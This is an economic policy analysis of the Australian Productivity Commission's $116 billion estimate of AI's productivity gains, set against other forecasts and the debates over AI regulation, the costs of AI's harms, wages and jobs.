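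Several other estimates for Australia are close to $116 billion, which makes the number look better supported than it is. EY's *AI productivity gains could deliver up to $116bn boost to Australia’s economy* (2026) is the nearest match, with a range of $95 billion to $116 billion by 2036. In *Technology and the Future of Central Banking at the RBA*, the central bank's governor, Bullock, cited a range of $45 billion to $115 billion a year by 2030, for generative AI only. An earlier forecast by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia has the same upper figure. OpenAI has also promoted a figure of $115 billion a year.

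| Who gives the figure | Figure | What it measures | Date | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission | $116 billion | Yearly gain in GDP, or 4.3% of GDP in 2023-24 | After ten years | Advises government and campaigns for productivity reform |
| EY | $95–116 billion | Gain in GDP of 2.6 to 3.2% | 2036 | Sells consulting services |
| Bullock | $45–115 billion | Yearly gain from generative AI alone | 2030 | Central bank with nothing to sell |
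| Treasury | 1.2% a year | Growth in labour productivity from all causes | Long run | Government budget projections depend on it |

EY's figure is the only one in the table from a full model of the economy, but it is not an independent check on what AI can do. EY says its productivity assumptions are broadly consistent with the Commission's, and its central estimate for MFP is 2.2%, compared with the Commission's 2.3%. EY's range is much too narrow to represent the uncertainty. Its low and high cases change the assumed productivity gains by only 10% in either direction, whereas published estimates differ many-fold.

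EY's results are more useful for checking the Commission's last step, converting productivity into dollars. The Commission's assumption about extra capital turns a 2.3% MFP gain into a 4.3% gain. EY instead models how investment, employment and industries would respond, and finds that a 2.4% MFP gain raises GDP by only 3.2%. Both estimates come to $116 billion because EY applies its smaller percentage to a larger economy, apparently the one it expects in 2036. If each point of MFP added as much to GDP in the Commission's calculation as it does in EY's, the Commission's $116 billion would fall to about $80 billion. Cherelle Murphy, EY's chief economist for the region, also says the gain depends on businesses turning the technology into investment, capacity and output.

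Treasury also relies on the Commission's work to judge how much AI might contribute to its central assumption. Much of the apparent agreement among EY, Treasury and the Commission therefore comes from starting with the same estimate.

### Browne's objection

Bill Browne, by contrast, argued in September 2026 in The Point, the Australia Institute's website, that the official figures are far too small for the way ministers and officials talk about AI. The Intergenerational Report mentions AI 478 times, more often than productivity (399) and about 12 times as often as climate change (39). Yet it forecasts productivity growth of 1.2% a year, which Browne says is what Australia had ten years ago, before ChatGPT. He makes the same complaint about the Commission, which wrote that AI "could transform the global economy" but put the gain at between $26 billion and $116 billion in an economy of $2.7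 trillion. He finds it convenient that such figures imply enough growth to keep things roughly as they are, but not enough to worry people.

The mismatch he describes is real. Chalmers calls AI the biggest economic transformation of our lifetime and compares it with the mechanisation of cotton spinning, when British output rose tenfold in 40 years. That is about 6% a year, though only in a single industry. The Commission's estimate for AI comes to about 0.4% a year.

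But Browne misreads the estimate in two ways. He takes $116 billion as the top of the Commission's range, although it corresponds to an MFP gain of 2.3% and the Commission thought the gain would probably be larger. He also says that if the Commission's modelling is right, AI will have fallen far short of human intelligence. The modelling can't show that, because the Commission started by assuming how many tasks AI could help with and how much labour it would save, and then worked out the economic effect. An AI that could do everything an accountant does would not fit those assumptions.

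Wood's best reply to Browne is that the Commission estimated what AI could add to the tasks people already do, and did not try to forecast everything it might change. Someone could consistently expect a gain of at least 4% from those tasks and also believe that AI might transform the economy through faster invention. But this defence means the $116 billion estimate does not cover transformation, so ministers who want to make that case need other evidence. The figure is also not a true minimum, because it would fall by half if firms took up only half of the uses the Commission expects.

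## What the figure can and cannot show about regulation, costs and who gains

In her Press Club address, Wood went straight from the size of the gain to a warning about regulation. Her argument ran like this:

- AI is likely to bring Australia a large economic gain.
- Its risks are mainly existing ones, and laws on matters such as product safety, discrimination and fraud already cover most of the harms.
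- Overseas, broad regulation of technology has reduced innovation, digital jobs and investment.
- Australia therefore "must not regulate our way out of this opportunity", and should urgently fill the gaps in existing law instead of passing an overarching AI law.

The $116 billion estimate supports only the claim that the gain is large. It does not show whether existing law covers AI's harms or how much a new law would reduce the gain.

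### The gain from AI and the cost of a law

An economist would estimate the cost of an AI law by comparing the gain from AI with and without the law. The Productivity Commission estimated only the total gain. In the appendix to its final report, the Commission wrote that it had been unable to estimate the effects of AI reforms directly, and offered the $116 billion as one of several "useful benchmarks" for thinking about what reforms might do.

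Unlike the $116 billion for AI, two other figures from the five inquiries are estimates of a policy's effect. The Commission proposed cutting the company tax rate to 20% for businesses with turnover under $1 billion and charging all businesses a 5% tax on cash flow. According to its modelling, this would raise investment by $7.4 billion and GDP by $14.6 billion. Its estimate of $13 billion a year for the data reforms, which cover data sharing, privacy law and financial reporting, is rougher, because one method gave a gain below 0.5% of GDP and another gave at least 1%. Wood quoted the tax and AI figures in the same speech, which could leave the impression that a decision about AI law is worth eight times as much as one about company tax.

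The Commission's defence that the figure is a benchmark is fair but incomplete. Because the estimated gain is so large, even a law with a modest effect on adoption would matter. If a law led firms to use AI for 63% of suitable tasks instead of 70%, the Commission's formula would put the loss at $11.6 billion a year, nearly as much as the data reforms are worth. If the law affected only a few high-risk uses and adoption fell to 69%, the loss would be about $1.7 billion a year. If clear rules made firms more confident and adoption rose to 77%, the law would add $11.6 billion a year. The estimate does not show which of these outcomes is most likely.

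The Productivity Commission never modelled an Australia with stricter laws, so its calculation does not make the $116 billion gain conditional on avoiding them. The Commission's publicity blurred this. When it released the interim report, it followed the estimate with a warning from Stephen King that economy-wide AI rules could make Australia "fall behind the curve". Cyber Daily's *Chalmers & Productivity Commission bullish on AI, but others not so sure* presented the $116 billion as a boost that regulations could hinder. Edward Santow, co-director of the Human Technology Institute and a former Human Rights Commissioner, went further in an article on the website of his university, UTS. He wrote that Australia would get the money only if it gave up some important legal protections, which the Commission did not claim.

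### Evidence on regulation and investment

The evidence that regulation can hold back innovation comes mostly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The Productivity Commission cites studies finding that, relative to the United States, European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and investment in technology ventures fell by 24%. It also cites a finding that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. The Commission acknowledges that most of the evidence is short-term and that firms may have adapted since.

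Davis and colleagues reply that this leaves out the harms the GDPR has probably prevented, and they are right that a study of costs alone cannot show whether a law was worth having. They also point to California, which has strict data protection rules and a thriving technology industry, but it is a weak counterexample because its industry has many other advantages.

There is also a difficulty that applies to Wood's argument in particular. The GDPR is not a law about one technology. It covers personal data whatever software a firm uses, and in that respect it is the technology-neutral kind of law that the Commission prefers. The European evidence suggests that a demanding law can deter investment, but not that an AI law would do more damage than an equally demanding general one. (The Commission could answer that the GDPR prescribes procedures instead of outcomes, which was also one of its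 complaints about the government's AI proposals.)

Evidence from Australian industry about AI regulation is mixed. The Australian Information Industry Association told the inquiry that uncertainty about future AI rules was creating a "wait-and-see" effect and dampening investment. But the accounting software company MYOB mainly wanted to know what the rules would be, and Montu, a health company, said that a lack of clear regulation also creates risks. The Commission was unsure how far policy explains Australia's slow adoption of AI.

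Davis and colleagues use the same uncertainty to argue for a law. Drawing on research with the e61 Institute, an economics think tank, they say that firms hold back from long-term investments in AI when they don't know who will be liable for mistakes or how they may use data. Customers and workers also hold back if they don't trust the technology. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, only 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI, and 78% worried about bad outcomes.

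The Commission agrees that consistent regulation builds trust, so the dispute is largely about timing. It wants agencies to review existing law first, because new rules would overlap with old ones and take years to test in court. Davis and colleagues would quickly review the riskiest areas while drafting a new law, because a comprehensive review would prolong the uncertainty and might lead governments to legislate hastily after a scandal. Both positions are reasonable, but neither side has measured how much its preferred order would change AI adoption.

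### How far existing law reaches

Wood has a stronger case when she says that few of AI's harms are entirely new. A scam is fraud whether a person or a chatbot writes the message. The Commission argues that AI mostly makes familiar harms cheaper to cause and more common, and that governments should concentrate on the added risk. Its best example is sexual deepfakes, fake images that used to take skill and money to make. In 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake, so the law will still apply when the technology changes.

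But existing law can be inadequate even for familiar harms. The Treasury found that the definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law may need to change to make clear which company in an AI supply chain is responsible. The regulator of medicines and medical devices found a similar problem in its own legislation. The Commission also accepts that AI may make it harder to prove who caused a harm.

Davis and colleagues agree that technology-neutral law should be the default. They also want a flexible "framework" law with common definitions and a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision is liable for its effects, even if they used AI to make it. The Commission thinks a single approach to liability would be too rigid, because some sectors wouldn't need it and it wouldn't be enough in others.

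In 2026 Walker asked Wood how the Commission's approach could most plausibly turn out to be wrong. Wood said it would have limitations if AI posed many risks outside existing legal frameworks. She also thought economists should take seriously the possibility that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. But she said an Australian AI Act would not prevent that, because the danger would come from systems overseas. She preferred international cooperation and the work of Australia's new AI Safety Institute, and considered both almost certainly worth their relatively low cost.

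That argument is about what an Australian law could achieve, and it would be just as strong if AI added nothing to GDP. It is less convincing for everyday harms from foreign products. Davis and colleagues note that Meta, the owner of Facebook, let Europeans stop it from training AI on their personal data but did not offer Australians the same choice, because Australian law did not require it.

### What the harms might cost

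Davis and colleagues' main objection to the estimate is that the Commission put a dollar figure on the benefits of AI but not on the harms. One of their examples is scams, which cost Australians $2.7 billion in 2023 and over $2 billion in 2024. Losses then rose by more than 25% in early 2025, and a news report attributed the increase to AI. Davis and colleagues infer an extra cost of around $500 million a year from this increase.

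They also cite Robodebt, an automated government scheme that issued false debt notices to welfare recipients. The government expected it to save $1.7 billion over five years but paid out $2.4 billion. In the Netherlands, a system that used machine learning led officials to falsely accuse 35,000 families of childcare fraud, at a cost of at least $1.8 billion.

These sums are small beside $116 billion a year. The scam figure is less than 0.5% of that, and the compensation payments were one-off. The Institute's submission treats the $116 billion as a ten-year total, which makes the gap look narrower. Robodebt used a crude formula, not AI, as Davis and colleagues acknowledge. The amounts are also hard to compare with GDP. Money that a scammer steals changes hands without necessarily reducing output, and a compensation payment is a poor measure of what the victims went through.

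For that reason, the stronger part of their case is that governments can't simply offset such harms against economic growth, which is little comfort to a family that officials have wrongly accused of fraud. The Institute recommended independent modelling of AI's harms, but the Commission's final report still put no dollar figure on them. A proper test of a law would compare the harm it prevents with the gain lost because of it, and nobody has estimated either.

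UTS also reports Santow's charge that the Commission applies a double standard by expecting stronger proof from people facing harm than from companies predicting benefits. The charge has some merit. The Commission wanted evidence that existing law had failed before it would consider an AI law, but it accepted an even split between custom and prebuilt AI tools without citing evidence. In the Commission's defence, a law imposes costs on firms as soon as it takes effect, while a forecast does not require anyone to act.

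The Institute questions the estimated gain as well as the missing costs. Davis and colleagues cite an MIT study in which 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI, and a survey in which, by their account, 66% of developers said that checking and correcting AI's output had slowed them down. They also cite a Danish study of 25,000 workers that found no significant effect on earnings or hours. The MIT result is the most relevant here, because the Commission's formula counts the savings from successful uses without subtracting what firms waste on failed ones. The Danish result is weaker evidence, since output can rise while earnings and hours stay the same. All three studies date from 2025, when AI could do less unaided than it can now. Davis and colleagues say they do not dispute the strong case for adopting AI and are only asking the Commission to test its projections more rigorously.

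### Business and union responses

The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, and the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), the union for journalists and other creative workers, both have an obvious stake in how AI is regulated. Smith, in *AI productivity roundtable*, reported that the council welcomed the interim report's "sensible middle ground approach to regulation". The MEAA condemned the report's resistance to new laws.

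Per Capita, a progressive think tank, objected that the Commission was repeating the technology industry's messages. In its paper *AI is the not silver bullet to a sluggish economy* (2025), Jordan Guiao called this "startling" and asked for a national AI Act and an AI commissioner. The Commission's messages did resemble the industry's, but that doesn't show that the Commission was wrong, and the Commission and the industry later took different positions on copyright.

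In its interim report, the Commission asked for views on letting AI developers copy Australian works without permission. Information Age reported that Wood defended the question in the discussion after her Press Club speech, saying overseas developers were already using Australian content while local ones faced uncertainty and high costs. After a backlash from artists and publishers, the Commission recommended leaving copyright law unchanged and monitoring the problem for three years.

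CPA Australia, an accounting body, complained that the Commission had offered no incentives or practical support to help small businesses adopt AI, according to Cyber Daily. If the $116 billion depends on firms using AI for 70% of suitable tasks, the estimate supports providing that help at least as much as it supports avoiding an AI law.

### Why $4,300 of output is not $4,300 of income

Wood's $4,300 per person measures output, and households receive only part of its value. The union MEAA doubted in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) that higher productivity still "trickles down" to real wages.

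If workers kept the 53% share of income used in the Commission's estimate, about $61 billion of the $116 billion would go to them as higher pay, or $2,300 per Australian before tax. The other $55 billion would go to the owners of capital. Some of that would only replace worn-out equipment, and some would go to owners overseas. Nearly half of the estimate depends on new equipment and buildings, and foreign investors would probably finance part of these. Their profits would count towards Australia's GDP but would not be Australian income.

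Fees that Australian firms pay to foreign AI companies are imports, so GDP already excludes them. If those companies raised their prices, the $116 billion would shrink.

MEAA's doubt matters because a small change in the workers' share would make a large difference to total pay. If the share fell from 53% to 52% while GDP rose by 4.3%, total pay would rise by about $34 billion instead of $61 billion. If the share fell to just under 51%, total pay would not rise at all. The Commission's calculation assumes that the share stays the same, but AI could well lower it, particularly where it replaces workers and the firm still needs all its equipment.

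Wood told Walker that incomes tend to move with labour productivity. She conceded that if most people lost their jobs, it would be a poor guide to how they were faring, though she does not expect that to happen. She is fairly relaxed about monopoly. Social media companies became dominant because people join the network their friends use, but a firm can switch AI models fairly easily, so competition should hold prices down. She expects chipmakers to keep a lot of market power, however, and she wants regulators to watch for mergers and for anything that makes switching harder. Davis and colleagues are more worried that a few large companies, many of which arrange their operations and tax affairs overseas, will take most of the gain.

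On jobs, Wood relies on Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's adviser on the workforce. It found that AI could automate most of the work in about 4% of occupations and was more likely to help people do their jobs in another 31%. Wood gives the example of radiologists. AI can read scans at least as well as they can, but their numbers have grown in the United States because someone still has to talk to patients and take responsibility for mistakes. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may also buy more of it, which would keep the remaining staff busy. Her main worry is for young people, who learn a profession by doing the routine work that AI now does.

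In the same agency's modelling, AI reduces employment at first, compared with a future without AI, and adds jobs only later. The agency also found that women, older workers, First Nations people and people with disability may face greater risks than others. The people who lose jobs early may not be the ones who get the new jobs, and an average of $4,300 per person would not show this.

Wood favours retraining and says firms should consult their workers about new technology, but she would worry if workers or unions gained a right to veto it.

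### What the government decided

The Commission's advice was aimed mainly at a September 2024 government proposal to turn ten voluntary safety standards, or "guardrails", into legal requirements for AI in high-risk settings. Developers and businesses would have had to test their systems, plan for risks and be open about the data they used. In its interim report of August 2025, the Commission called for a pause until agencies had finished reviewing existing law. Julie Abramson told Smith that this did not mean less regulation, and Chalmers promised a "middle path".

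Two weeks later, Information Age noted reports that the government had moved away from an AI Act after the Commission's comments. The timing suggests that the advice had some influence, but it doesn't show how much the $116 billion estimate contributed to that influence.

The change became official in the National AI Plan, which the government released shortly before the Productivity Commission completed its final report in December. The plan relies on Australia's existing, largely technology-neutral laws, and the new AI Safety Institute is to test emerging systems and work with regulators. The Commission welcomed the plan and urged the government to commit explicitly to using AI-specific regulation only as a last resort.

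The Commission considered the guardrails good voluntary guidance but objected to making them compulsory. It argued that the proposal took no account of what existing law could do and prescribed procedures without directly preventing harm. The proposal would also have classed every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could have included ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. The last objection matters most for the $116 billion estimate, because a rule covering common chatbots would affect far more of the work in the Commission's calculation than one limited to, say, medical devices.

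The government kept to this course in the first half of 2026. Grattan (2026), in *AI’s opportunities and risks front and centre on Albanese government’s agenda*, reported in July that the government had left AI to individual ministers and regulators, although the former industry minister, Ed Husic, had favoured an overarching law and current ministers still held a range of views. The government's new demands of the industry were mostly about data centres. In March it published expectations covering water, electricity, skilled jobs and favourable access to computing for local start-ups. Wood told Walker that the government was right to focus on water and power, but she was wary of adding further requirements.
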